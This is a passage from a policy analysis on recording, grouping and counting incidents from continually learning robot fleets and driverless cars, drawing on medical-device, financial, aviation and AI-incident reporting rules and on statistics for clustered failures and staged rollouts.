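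Even an uncensored entry may be too vague. NHTSA describes the version field as a trade name or other designator, and a name such as "fifth generation" could cover years of releases. A company must send an updated report if it learns something new about certain details, but the version is not one of them. NHTSA does say that a company should contact the agency about an error.

Companies have some reason to keep version names secret, since a dated series of them would show competitors how often a company releases software. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but it wants a strong presumption that the facts of a crash on a public road are public. NHTSA could replace each version name with an arbitrary code, which would hide the names but still let researchers group crashes by version.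 Competitors might guess something about release dates from the codes, but that seems a minor drawback.

### Policies that disappear

When a fleet learns continuously, even the company may no longer have the evidence needed to trace a failure. The training store in *Learning from Fleet Experience* keeps only a rolling window of recent successes, and the system uses failed attempts as temporary search queries. It also writes new attempts to disk in batches of eight, which could preserve the failures if the company keeps those files.

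Some of the most important recordings may never be saved to disk. Each robot's control program keeps the current attempt in memory until an operator has labelled it, so if the program crashes halfway through, the partial recording is lost. This design is sensible for training, which needs complete attempts, but a robot that lost power while swinging an arm towards somebody might leave no recording of the swing.

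Old policies can disappear in the same way. The training computers periodically save copies for crash recovery, but these may not include every version the robots used. Repeating the training doesn't reliably recreate a missing version, because recordings arrive in a different order each time and small differences accumulate. If the saved versions just before and just after the missing one both fail the same test, the missing one probably had the fault too. If only the later one fails, the test can't show whether the missing one had the fault.

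A company could instead save every version before any robot uses it, and automatically lock all robots' recordings from the minutes before and after any collision, emergency stop or operator intervention. It would still lose recordings of events that nobody noticed at the time. Keeping everything isn't always acceptable either, especially for home robots, whose recordings show people's private lives.

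The policies need much less storage than the recordings. A policy with three billion parameters, roughly the size of π0, takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving 20 versions a day for a year would take about 44 terabytes, less than three days of recordings from the 96 robots.

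## How do existing rules group repeated incidents?

Even with every version saved, a company may need weeks to prove that several failures share a cause, and reports are usually due sooner. Some rules outside robotics therefore group incidents on simpler evidence, such as a matching model number or an apparent cause. Medical-device rules do this mainly to reduce the number of reports about problems that regulators already know. EU rules for banks and digital services do it to obtain a report that would not otherwise exist, because each incident is too small to report alone. (US vehicle defect reports and nuclear event reports also cover several failures at once, but only after someone has identified a defect or a single cause.)

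| Rule | Grouping test | Window | Who decides | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices, periodic summaries | Similar serious incidents with the same device or type, if the problem is already understood or under control | Set by agreement | Maker and a coordinating authority | Depends on the agreed format |
| EU medical devices, trend reports | Minor incidents that become significantly more frequent or severe than expected | Set by the maker | Maker | Differences between versions of one model |
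| US medical devices, quarterly summaries | Malfunctions with the same brand, model and problem code | Three months | Maker, for device types the FDA allows | The date of each malfunction |
| EU finance | Two or more incidents with the same apparent root cause that are major when combined | Six months | Company | Separate figures for each incident |
| EU digital services | Two or more incidents with the same apparent root cause and a large combined loss | Six months | Company | Harm that costs the company little |
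| Airbus A320 order | Aircraft with the same computer, software and configuration | None | Airbus, then regulators | The injuries, which the order doesn't mention |
| AI Incident Database | Same causative factors, similar harms, same system | None | Editors | A full entry for each repeat |
| OECD framework | A "series of events" | None | Whoever files the report | How many events there were |

### Summaries of known problems

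In the EU, the maker of a medical device normally reports each serious incident separately. Article 87(9) of the Medical Device Regulation lets it send periodic summaries instead when similar serious incidents occur with the same device or type of device. The maker must have found the root cause or taken corrective action, or the incidents must be common and well documented. The maker must also agree the arrangement with a coordinating national authority, which consults the other authorities concerned.

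Suppose an update makes a surgical robot's arm drift in a way that could have seriously harmed a patient. The maker reports the first few cases one by one. Once its engineers have traced the drift to the update, and the authority agrees, the next 30 cases could go into one summary. This saves a lot of work if the engineers are right. But if a second fault starts to cause the same drift, its first cases may also go into the summary, wrongly attributed to the update.

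*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires authorities to coordinate their assessments if there is concern about a cluster of serious incidents in more than one member state. The incidents need only involve the same device or type of device from the same maker, so authorities don't have to know the cause before they coordinate.

The US has a more mechanical rule. The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions. Since 2018 it has let makers of many types of device report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) sets out the current conditions. A maker files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and problem code (a standard label for what went wrong). Summaries of malfunctions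 that it learns about between January and March are due by 30 April, so a malfunction it learns about on 1 January may not be reported for almost four months. An individual report would normally be due within 30 days.

Problem codes don't reliably separate one fault from another. If an update makes three robot models both drift and freeze, the maker could file six summaries about a single fault. Two unrelated faults that make the same model drift would share one summary.

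Each summary gives the number of malfunctions, a description, the serial or lot numbers and the results of any investigation. The public can read the summaries in the FDA's database of device reports, according to the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. The required fields do not include the date of each malfunction, so a reader who sees 30 drifts in a quarter can't tell whether they were spread evenly or all came in the week after an update.

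The exceptions to the US programme would be especially useful for robots. A maker must individually report every death or serious injury, and the first malfunction of any new type. Once it reports a recall to correct a malfunction, it must also individually report later malfunctions of the same nature until the recall ends, so that the FDA can see how often they still happen and whether the remedy is working. Under a similar rule for driverless cars, Waymo would have had to file a report each time one of its cars entered a closed freeway lane while the June 2026 recall was open.

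The programme also prevents one kind of double counting. If a manufacturer discovers that a malfunction included in an earlier summary injured somebody, it files an individual report and reduces the summary's total by one.

The FDA generally doesn't consider a product category for the programme until the category has existed for two years. The same precaution makes sense for learning robots, because nobody yet knows which of their malfunctions are routine.

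### Trends in minor incidents

A trend report covers incidents that are not serious enough to report individually. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires one when such incidents, or expected side effects, show a statistically significant increase in frequency or severity. The report is required only if the increase could significantly change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks.

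The maker decides in advance how many incidents to expect. It also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and records them in its monitoring plan, according to MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from a group that represents EU governments. These choices can determine whether anyone learns of a bad update.

For example, a maker might expect two harmless arm drifts a month across all its surgical robots, and count an increase as significant if chance would produce it less than 1 percent of the time. The robots have two drifts in January, two in February, and seven in March, after an update at the start of that month. If the maker checks each month, the March increase is significant, because chance would produce seven or more drifts only about 0.5 percent of the time. If it checks each quarter, it compares 11 drifts with an expected six.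 Chance would produce 11 or more about 4 percent of the time, so the increase is not significant.

In the draft guidance, "device" means a model, not a single unit. This suits a fleet because the maker has to combine incidents from different hospitals. Under an earlier draft, the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), makers should count incidents worldwide, even though EU authorities need a report only if at least one happened in their area. A maker that sends the same software to 40 countries would then look for a fault across all 40 at once.

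Robots of the same model can run different versions of its software. If a new version on a tenth of the robots triples their rate of drifting, the rate for the whole model rises by only 20 percent. A staged rollout would therefore make the increase harder to see unless the maker also compared versions.

Another weakness is that a fault the maker hadn't foreseen can come to count as expected. Under the draft guidance, the maker assesses a new type of incident and, if it isn't serious, adds it to the risk file with an expected frequency. If the maker bases that frequency on the months after a bad update, the fault can continue at the same rate without counting as an increase. The maker must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which offers some protection, but no outside authority automatically checks that decision at the time.

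### Planned changes to learning devices

An expected rate of incidents is hard to set for a device that keeps changing. US law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and install them, and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. FDA guidance recommends that the plan cover monitoring after an update where appropriate, and state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between devices.

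These plans don't group incidents, and the maker still has to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in the usual way. The FDA can require a plan to include a notification requirement for when the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. A plan would be useful to investigators mainly because the maker commits to a measure of success before the update. If a surgical robot's arm was supposed to stay within one millimetre of its target after retraining, investigators can easily collect cases where it drifted further and compare them with how the previous version performed. Without a measure agreed in advance, the maker could decide afterwards that a two-millimetre drift was normal for a learning device.

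### Small outages that add up

EU banks and other financial companies have to report major computer incidents to their supervisors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) also makes them look for smaller incidents that belong together. Recurring incidents count as one major incident if:

- they have happened at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
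- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

All but the smallest companies must check for such groups every month. The European Commission explains that repeated incidents with a similar cause can indicate serious weaknesses in how a company manages risk, even if each one does little damage.

An incident normally counts as major only if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of several thresholds, though some break-ins by attackers qualify without a second threshold. Suppose a bank's payment service fails in February, April and June because the same program runs out of memory. Each outage lasts 50 minutes, costs the bank €40,000 and affects 4 percent of the service's customers, all in one country. None of the outages leads to press coverage, repeated complaints or data loss.

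| | February only | February and April | All three | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 50 minutes | 100 minutes | 150 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Cost | €40,000 | €80,000 | €120,000 | More than €100,000 |
| Customers affected | 4% | 4–8% | 4–12% | More than 10% |
| Major incident? | No | No | Yes | Two thresholds crossed |

The bank would not have to report any of these outages alone, or the first two together. The June outage takes both the total downtime and the total cost over their thresholds, so the bank has to report all three as one major incident.

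The Regulation doesn't explain how to combine the figures. Adding the costs is straightforward, and adding the downtime seems reasonable. How to count the customers is less clear, because each incident may have affected the same 4 percent or a different 4 percent.

Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) reproduces a later rule under which companies provide information about recurring incidents "in an aggregated form". The supervisor therefore learns less about each outage than it would from separate reports. For example, a total of 150 minutes doesn't show whether the outages were getting longer.

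Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets a similar rule for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) gives the same first two conditions, that at least two incidents occur within six months and that they have the same apparent root cause. The third condition is purely financial. Together, the incidents must have caused, or be capable of causing, a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5 percent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. For a provider with a turnover of €8 million, the limit is €400,000, so two outages that meet the first two conditions and cost it €250,000 each would count as one significant incident.

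This threshold would work badly for robots. If a cloud provider's outages repeatedly left delivery robots standing on pedestrian crossings, but cost the provider only €1,000 each time, the provider would reach the limit only after more than 400 outages within six months. A rule for robots would need to add up a measure of danger instead, such as the number of times a robot entered a traffic lane or the minutes it spent there.

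The word "apparent" would be worth copying because it lets a company group incidents on its best explanation so far, without first proving the cause. The drawback is that the company also writes the explanation. If the bank attributed the February outage to "memory" and the April one to "heavy traffic", the two would no longer have the same apparent cause, and the total would start again. To notice this, a supervisor would need to see the smaller incidents, which the company doesn't have to report.

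### One event and 6,000 aircraft

Aviation regulators can act on a whole fleet after a single event. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air when its nose pitched down without a command from the pilots. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). French investigators recorded that the dive lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as one flight-control computer took over from another (BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*).

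At first the cause appeared to be one broken part. JetBlue told the FAA that the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers was faulty. Its technicians replaced it, tested the system and cleared it for further use, according to the report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. If the new computer ran the same software, the aircraft still had the defect.

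Twenty-nine days after the dive, Airbus warned airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that the "ELAC B" computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Earlier software on the same computer was not affected, and neither was any software on a different model of the computer. Airlines had to go back to version L103+ before the next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this compulsory the same day in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), and the FAA issued a matching order.

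Airbus counted about 6,000 aircraft that might need the change, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed it (Airbus (2025)). The orders cover more than those 6,000 aircraft because they also prohibit airlines from changing an unaffected aircraft into an affected one. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applies to 2,007 aircraft registered in the US, but only about 550 were in the group that might need new software or a new computer. An older A320 with version L104 was in that group only if it also had a certain type of wingtip or a function that reduces the load on its wings.

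Regulators have been more cautious about the cause than Airbus or the press. The European and US orders do not mention solar flares. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". Belgium's space-weather centre considers a high-energy particle the most likely trigger (SIDC's *Single Event Upset*). Such a particle can change a 0 in the computer's memory to a 1, or the reverse. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026) attributes the particle to a distant exploding star, not the Sun, and reports that version L104 did not catch the error. The NTSB had not published its final report when that article appeared in August.

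The orders didn't depend on settling this, because the FAA needed to find only that the unsafe condition was "likely to exist or develop on other products of the same type design". A rule that required a second dive or a statistical trend would have left thousands of aircraft flying with software that could, in the worst case, have moved the elevator hard enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. The remedy was also quick, at an estimated three hours of work per aircraft, although the groundings disrupted flights around the world.

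A robot maker could use the same reasoning if one of its robots nearly crushed somebody and the others had the same hardware and software. That reasoning would be much harder to justify if the robot had dropped a parcel. The A320 case also shows why a group should stay open to new members. EASA invites reports of similar failures on aircraft that its order doesn't cover, in case the same condition exists elsewhere.

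### Incidents, issues and variants

Public collections of AI incidents have looser tests, partly because their editors depend on what other people have published. The AI Incident Database records incidents, "variants" that repeat an incident already on file, and "issues", which are risks that have not yet led to an incident. If the delivery company's engineers had discovered the kerb fault before any robot fell, the database could have recorded it as an issue.

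This category fits fleets well because a defect can be recorded before it causes an event. The variant test is harder to apply. A reporter may describe two robots in the road without saying which software they ran or why they left the pavement, so an editor has to guess whether the causes match. It is also unclear whether a policy is still the "same system" after thousands of small updates. And with no time limit, an editor could record a fall that happens two years later, after a failed repair, as just another variant.

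The OECD defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events", so one report can cover many failures, but the definition has no criteria for when separate events form a series. The OECD's monitor has grouped events by common sense, with one entry for the stopped cars in Wuhan and one for Amazon's two drone crashes in Oregon. Common sense is less help when failures are weeks apart. If a faulty update led to 12 injuries over several weeks, one agency could report one incident and another could report 12, even if both used the OECD's reporting framework.

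### Which tests suit robots

Robots could use four tests from these rules: the same behaviour, the same version, the same apparent cause and a fixed window.

Behaviour is the best place to start because a company can usually describe what a robot did the same day. The description should name the danger, such as "entered a traffic lane", rather than the part that seems to have failed. A label like "navigation error" would have the same flaw as the FDA's problem codes.

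The version test works well for numbered releases, as it did for the A320, but the record should also include the hardware and settings. Requiring an exact match is too strict for a continually learning fleet. A policy that produced 20 versions a day would go through about 3,600 in six months, and hardly any two failures would involve the same version. It makes more sense to treat versions trained from one another as the same until a test shows that a particular version introduced or removed the fault.

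Six months seems a reasonable window, judging by Waymo's recalls. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026 and again from 1 October, so a six-month window would have linked the events despite the new software in between. However the 16 collisions with gates and chains were spread over about two years, at least four must have happened within some six-month period, yet Waymo decided on a recall 29 months after the first. A monthly check, as in finance, would be too slow for a fleet that can install an update overnight, so a company could instead search for matches whenever a new event comes in.

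The finance rule groups incidents only if they meet every condition. That would be a mistake for robots, because the version may have changed and the cause may be unknown for weeks. Two events with the same dangerous behaviour within six months should be enough to open a group. Evidence about versions and causes can then confirm or split the group, as long as the company keeps the time, place and version of each event, which are needed to tell a second fault from the first.

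Grouping shouldn't delay action on a single event that could easily have killed someone. It also shouldn't continue unchanged after a repair. If the delivery company installs a fix for the kerb fault and another robot drives into the road the next day, that incident needs its own report because it may be the first evidence that the fix doesn't work.

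## How should fleet-level failures be counted and added up?

Even after failures are grouped, a plain total can mislead. Waymo's June 2026 freeway recall cited one event on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. (The defect report NHTSA published also mentions "other events" without giving a number.) Thirteen is the right figure for how many times those cars entered a construction zone, and each entry could have killed a road worker. But that total is a poor basis for predicting how often such failures will happen, because 12 of the 13 came on two days.

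### What a cluster is worth

Clustered failures provide less information about a fleet than the same number of independent failures, just as a pollster learns less about a city from 13 people in three households than from 13 strangers. The size of this effect can be calculated.

Suppose causes arise independently and at random, on average λ of them in a given period, and each produces a cluster of *w* events. The total number of events then has:

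mean = λ × E(*w*)

variance = λ × E(*w*²)

E stands for the average over many clusters. The variance measures how much the total would differ from one such period to the next. Large clusters increase the variance sharply because their sizes are squared.

If every event were independent, the variance would equal the mean, so the variance divided by the square of the mean would be 1/*m* for an expected total of *m* events. For clustered events, the same ratio is E(*w*²) / (λ × E(*w*)²). Setting the two equal gives the number of independent events that would be just as uncertain:

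*m* = λ × E(*w*)² / E(*w*²)

An analyst can estimate this from the clusters that actually occurred:

effective number = (sum of cluster sizes)² / (sum of squared cluster sizes)

Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, use this formula in particle physics, where some detected particles count for more than others. They note that insurers use the same model for claims of different sizes. Unequal clusters greatly lower the effective number. In one of their examples, about 50 causes count as only 19 independent events because a fifth of them have ten times the weight of the rest.

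For Waymo's freeway events, the result depends on how an analyst groups them:

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events independent | Thirteen of 1 | 169/13 | 13 |
| One cause per date | 1, 5, 7 | 169/75 | 2.25 |
| The two Phoenix dates merged | 6, 7 | 169/85 | 1.99 |
| One common cause | 13 | 169/169 | 1 |

If the 13 events are independent, the long-run average for a similar period would probably lie between 7 and 22 (a 95 percent range). If all events on the same date share one cause, the range is roughly 2 to 44. Merging the two Phoenix dates hardly changes the effective number of independent events, because one of those dates has only a single event, which adds little to that number.

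The common shortcut of assuming that totals follow a bell curve would give a range of −4 to 30 for the same clusters. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) warns that this method can produce negative lower limits when events are rare, and proposes a method based on the gamma distribution. The range of 2 to 44 comes from a similar approach but is still rough. Bohm and Zech caution that their approximation is least accurate when the effective number is small.

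The model also makes assumptions that Waymo's events may not meet. According to *Approximating dependent rare events* (2013), the model works if the clusters are roughly independent and their sizes follow similar distributions. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, which may have cut the clusters short and changed the chance of another cluster. Grouping events by date also only approximates grouping them by cause. If one defect produced all 13 events, the effective number is 1.

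### Two different rates

Even when the effective number is 1, the other 12 events can still be useful evidence, depending on which rate an analyst wants to estimate.

In the kerb example, 12 delivery robots fell in about 2,000 passes in low sun. If they fell on different streets and days, the falls are independent once the defect is present, so each one counts as separate evidence of the failure rate. The estimated rate is then 0.6 percent per low-sun pass, with a range of about 0.3 to 1.0 percent. The company can use it to predict how many robots will fall next week if it does nothing.

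The same week is very weak evidence of how often the company's updates introduce a dangerous fault, because it contains only one such fault. The average number of these faults per week could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. A regulator that wants to compare two companies' engineering needs this second rate, and will need data from many updates to estimate it.

Waymo's seven events on 18 May could fall between these cases. If the seven cars met the same closure, the events are good evidence of what the software did there but much weaker evidence of what it would do at other closures.

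### False alarms from clusters

Clusters can also make a good update look bad. Suppose a warehouse installs a new version on half its robots, and the two halves do equal amounts of work. Six robots stop that week, all running the new version. If the stops were independent and the update made no difference, the chance of all six happening in that half would be 1 in 64. But if one jammed lift stopped all six, the chance would be 1 in 2.

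Microsoft has had this problem in its Azure cloud service, which rents out virtual machines. Several virtual machines run on each physical computer, so one hardware failure can interrupt many customers. In *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison*, Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2019) report that the variance of Azure's interruption counts was always much higher than the mean. When they simulated interruptions clustered in this way and applied a standard test that assumes independent events, the rate of false alarms was often far above the rate they had set.

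They kept the test but changed the threshold. They simulated two identical groups with realistic clusters and chose the threshold that gave the false-alarm rate they wanted. In the simulations, the test was then about as good at detecting real problems in clustered data as in independent data. It did worse when each failure raised the chance of another soon afterwards, which could also happen in a robot fleet if one stopped robot blocks the next.

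A follow-up, *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020), found that the simple test performed similarly to one designed for a kind of clustered data. This is encouraging for robot makers, who may not know exactly how their failures cluster. But Azure has far more failures to learn from than most robot fleets, and a company that has recorded only three clusters can't simulate realistic ones with much confidence.

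### Exposure for each version

Microsoft's measure also corrects for exposure. It counts interruptions per 100 virtual machines running for a year, and leaves out the time when machines are down. Otherwise a machine would look more reliable the longer it stayed broken, because it couldn't fail again. A measure for robots should likewise leave out the time they spend waiting for repair.

Exposure matters even when no events have occurred, because it limits how high the true rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is *r* events per mile, the chance of no events in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

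*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a well-known application of this bound. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's fatality rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality. At two million miles a week, roughly the pace of Waymo's fleet in autumn 2025, that would take more than two and a half years on unchanged software. If the company released a new version every four weeks, the fleet would drive about eight million miles on each one. Even with no fatalities, the upper bound on each version's fatality rate would be 34 times the human rate.

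Adding up the miles and crashes of all software versions can hide a bad version. Suppose ten versions drive eight million miles each, and the only crashes are eight caused by a fault in the current version. The combined rate is one crash per ten million miles, but the current version's rate is one per million.

People outside the companies can't make this comparison properly with the US crash data. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) explains that the "Mileage" field in the federal file holds the mileage of the car that crashed, so it can't be used as the fleet's exposure.

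Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tried to estimate Waymo's crash rates by city and version so that insurers could price the risk. The data contained 648 crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, but only three version labels. Waymo issued both its defective school-bus release and the hotfix during that period, and labels this broad are unlikely to distinguish them.

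Jang estimated the exposure, about 116 million miles, from Waymo's published totals and divided it among the cities. Those totals don't show how many miles each version drove. This may explain why the model gives the most common version label a crash rate about 14 times that of the next one. That version seems more likely to have driven most of the miles than to have been 14 times as dangerous.

The approach is still useful for small samples. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in risk, and blends each city's own crash rate with the overall average, giving more weight to cities with more data. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles but few miles driven, so a simpler version of the calculation gives its own record a weight of only 12 percent and estimates its rate at 6.12, close to the overall average of 5.59. An analyst could blend rates for software versions in the same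 way. But a new version with a real fault would also look close to average at first, so the blended rate shouldn't be the only check for faults.

Industry-wide estimates show how much exposure can affect incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that driverless vehicles covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes could have tripled without any change in risk per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incident counts with the miles companies reported to California. The raw counts and the rate per mile moved in different directions, which suggests that growing use explains the counts, although neither trend was statistically significant. The incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, so the average of 1.67 incidents per million miles is unreliable.

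Researchers without mileage data can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless and human-driven cars. Comparing software versions this way could show that side-on scrapes rose from 10 to 30 percent of crashes after an update, but not whether scrapes had become more common or other crashes rarer.

A continually learning fleet needs to count exposure automatically. The version labels in *Learning from Fleet Experience* would make this possible. Adding up the movements robots carried out would give each version's working time, even if a robot changed versions halfway through a task.

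### Evidence from older versions

Resetting the mileage count to zero after every update wastes a lot of evidence, since most of the software may be unchanged. But counting all the old miles as if nothing had changed is worse, because the update may have introduced a fault.

Zhao and colleagues worked out a cautious compromise. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that version A is 100 times safer than human drivers. Under their method, 69 million miles without a fatality are then enough to show with 95 percent confidence that A is at least as safe as a human. The company now releases version B. The number of fatality-free miles B needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

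| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles needed on B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure looks absurd because B needs more miles than A did, even though A's record is available. This happens because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting A but trusts B only because it resembles A, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with those beliefs. If the company has equally strong grounds for trusting B directly, it may do better to assess B from scratch.

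Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied a related method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They assumed 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult situations made up 9 percent of driving in summer and 14 percent in winter. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure could replace about 120 such situations in summer, and additional winter evidence helped less and less. They kept the software the same and left software updates for future work.

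An exchange rate of about eight to one shouldn't be copied for software, because the weather statistics that can support a claim about summer can't show that a new version is no worse. Confidence in the new version has to come from tests of it, such as replays of earlier failures. How much old evidence should count also depends on the type of failure. If an update changes only how a delivery robot opens its lid, most evidence about how it handles kerbs should still count. If engineers retrain the single policy that controls all the robot's movements, any skill might have changed, so the old record should count for much less until tests show otherwise.

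### What a staged rollout can detect

A staged rollout of driverless cars can miss a rare fault, just as the delivery company's 20-robot trial could. The following figures are only an illustration. A company installs a new version on 150 driverless cars, each of which drives 150 miles a day for seven days:

150 × 150 × 7 = 157,500 miles

If a fault causes an event once per million miles on average, the expected number of events is 0.1575. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1575), or about 15 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the company would need about 133 days with the same number of cars, or about 2,850 cars for a week.

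Clustering can lower that 15 percent. Suppose the fault still causes one event per million miles on average, but the events come in groups of four, as when several cars meet the same closed lane. Groups then occur once per four million miles on average, and the chance of seeing any event falls to about 4 percent if the trial cars all work in the same place. Scattering the trial cars across the whole fleet keeps the chance closer to 15 percent, because few groups will include more than one of them.

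The trial is much better at finding common faults. A fault that occurs once every 50,000 miles has a 96 percent chance of appearing during the week. If the trial misses the rare fault, a fleet of 3,800 cars driving the same distance each day would probably produce an event within about five days. Detection therefore has to continue after every car has the update.

*Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats deciding when to widen a release as a trade-off, because real use exposes defects sooner but failures there do more harm. If engineers are still finding many defects, the best choice is to keep the software in development. Failures are more serious when robots can injure people, which favours longer testing and smaller first stages.

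Engineers will also want to check the results every day, but if they repeat a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm daily and stop at the first alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5 percent. *Sequential tests* account for repeated checks. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses one to monitor new software features continuously and help decide whether to withdraw a feature, extend it to more users or wait. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) also applies sequential testing to new releases.

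The delivery company could use a simple version. Suppose its old software averaged one kerb drop a week across 1,000 robots, and it wants to detect a new version that is 12 times worse. After every drop, or at the end of each day, it calculates:

evidence = 12^*k* × e^(−11*b*)

Here *k* is the number of drops so far and *b* is the number the old version would have averaged over the same exposure. If the new version is no worse, this figure has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100, no matter how often the company checks.

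With the update on all 1,000 robots, *b* grows by 0.2 each working day. Two drops on Monday give a score of 16, which isn't enough to stop the update. Four by Tuesday evening give about 250, so the company would stop it on Tuesday instead of discovering 12 drops on Friday. If only 20 robots had the update, two drops in the first week would be enough, but there would probably be none. The calculation assumes that drops are independent, so several robots that fall at the same badly marked kerb within a few minutes should count once.

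Pandey and colleagues used their Azure simulations to recommend how long to wait between stages of a release. They treat the recommended wait for independent failures as a minimum, because clustered data may require a longer one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes another approach, by Bishop and colleagues, which links each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited time. As safe operation continues, the estimate improves and the company can justify a larger stage.

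### A linked record

A single total can't serve all these purposes, so it makes sense to keep three kinds of entry and link them:

- **An event entry** gives the time, place, unit, version, behaviour, trigger and harm for one event.
- **A cause entry** describes one suspected cause, the evidence for it, the versions it affects and any remedy.
- **A version entry** gives the version it came from, the units that ran it and when, and its exposure.

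The cause and version entries would each have four counts: events, people harmed, units exposed and exposure. In the kerb example, suppose engineers find that a worn bearing caused one of the 12 drops. The record would then look like this:

| Entry | Events | People harmed | Units exposed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: misjudges kerbs in low sun | 11 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 low-sun passes |
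| Cause: worn bearing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 200 passes |
| Version 41 | 12 | 0 | 1,000 | 200,000 passes |

The bearing row assumes that the company inspected the other robots and found no more worn bearings. Adding the rows together would count some events twice, because the version row already includes all the events in the two cause rows. Adding up the cause entries could also count an event twice, because an event can have two causes, as with many of the stopped cars in San Francisco's blackout. The total number of events should always come from the event entries.

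The links between versions and causes have to allow for several causes in one version, since NHTSA has published separate defect reports on flooded roads and freeway construction zones for the same Waymo system. They also have to allow for a cause that persists through several versions. If a fleet produces 20 versions a day, the company could combine the exposure of related versions in its published figures and keep the detailed entries for investigators.

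Later reports of the same event, whether updates or reports from another company, should go into the existing event entry.

### Merging, splitting and reopening causes

Once a company has opened a cause entry, it should change the grouping only for a stated reason:

| Change | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Merge two causes | A test shows that one specific condition produces both sets of events, or that correcting it prevents both |
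| Split a cause | A remedy stops only some of the events, or some happened on units without the suspected condition |
| Reopen a cause | The behaviour returns on a unit that already has the remedy |

If the behaviour appears on a unit that hasn't yet received the remedy, the event belongs in the existing cause entry but doesn't show that the remedy failed. This distinction would have helped with the school-bus events that happened while Waymo was still installing its hotfix.

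Reopening a cause entry is provisional. Under this kind of record, Waymo would have reopened the June entry when its cars entered closed freeway lanes again in October 2026. If tests later showed that a newer release had introduced a separate fault, Waymo would move the autumn events to a new cause entry and link it to the June one.

None of these changes should alter an event entry, and the old grouping should remain visible with the date and reason for the change, so that anyone can recalculate the effective number. For the spring freeway events, merging the causes would reduce that number from 2.25 to 1 but leave the event count at 13.

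### Makers that share a model

The record also needs a way to link makers whose robots use the same supplier's model. US defect reports already have a similar field. The form Waymo used for its freeway recall has space to list manufacturers that bought the defective equipment for their own vehicles, though Waymo left it blank.

For robots, each version entry could name the supplier's model and its version. If one maker reports a dangerous behaviour, the regulator could search for other makers that use the same model, then alert them and the supplier. It could do this without publishing who buys from whom.

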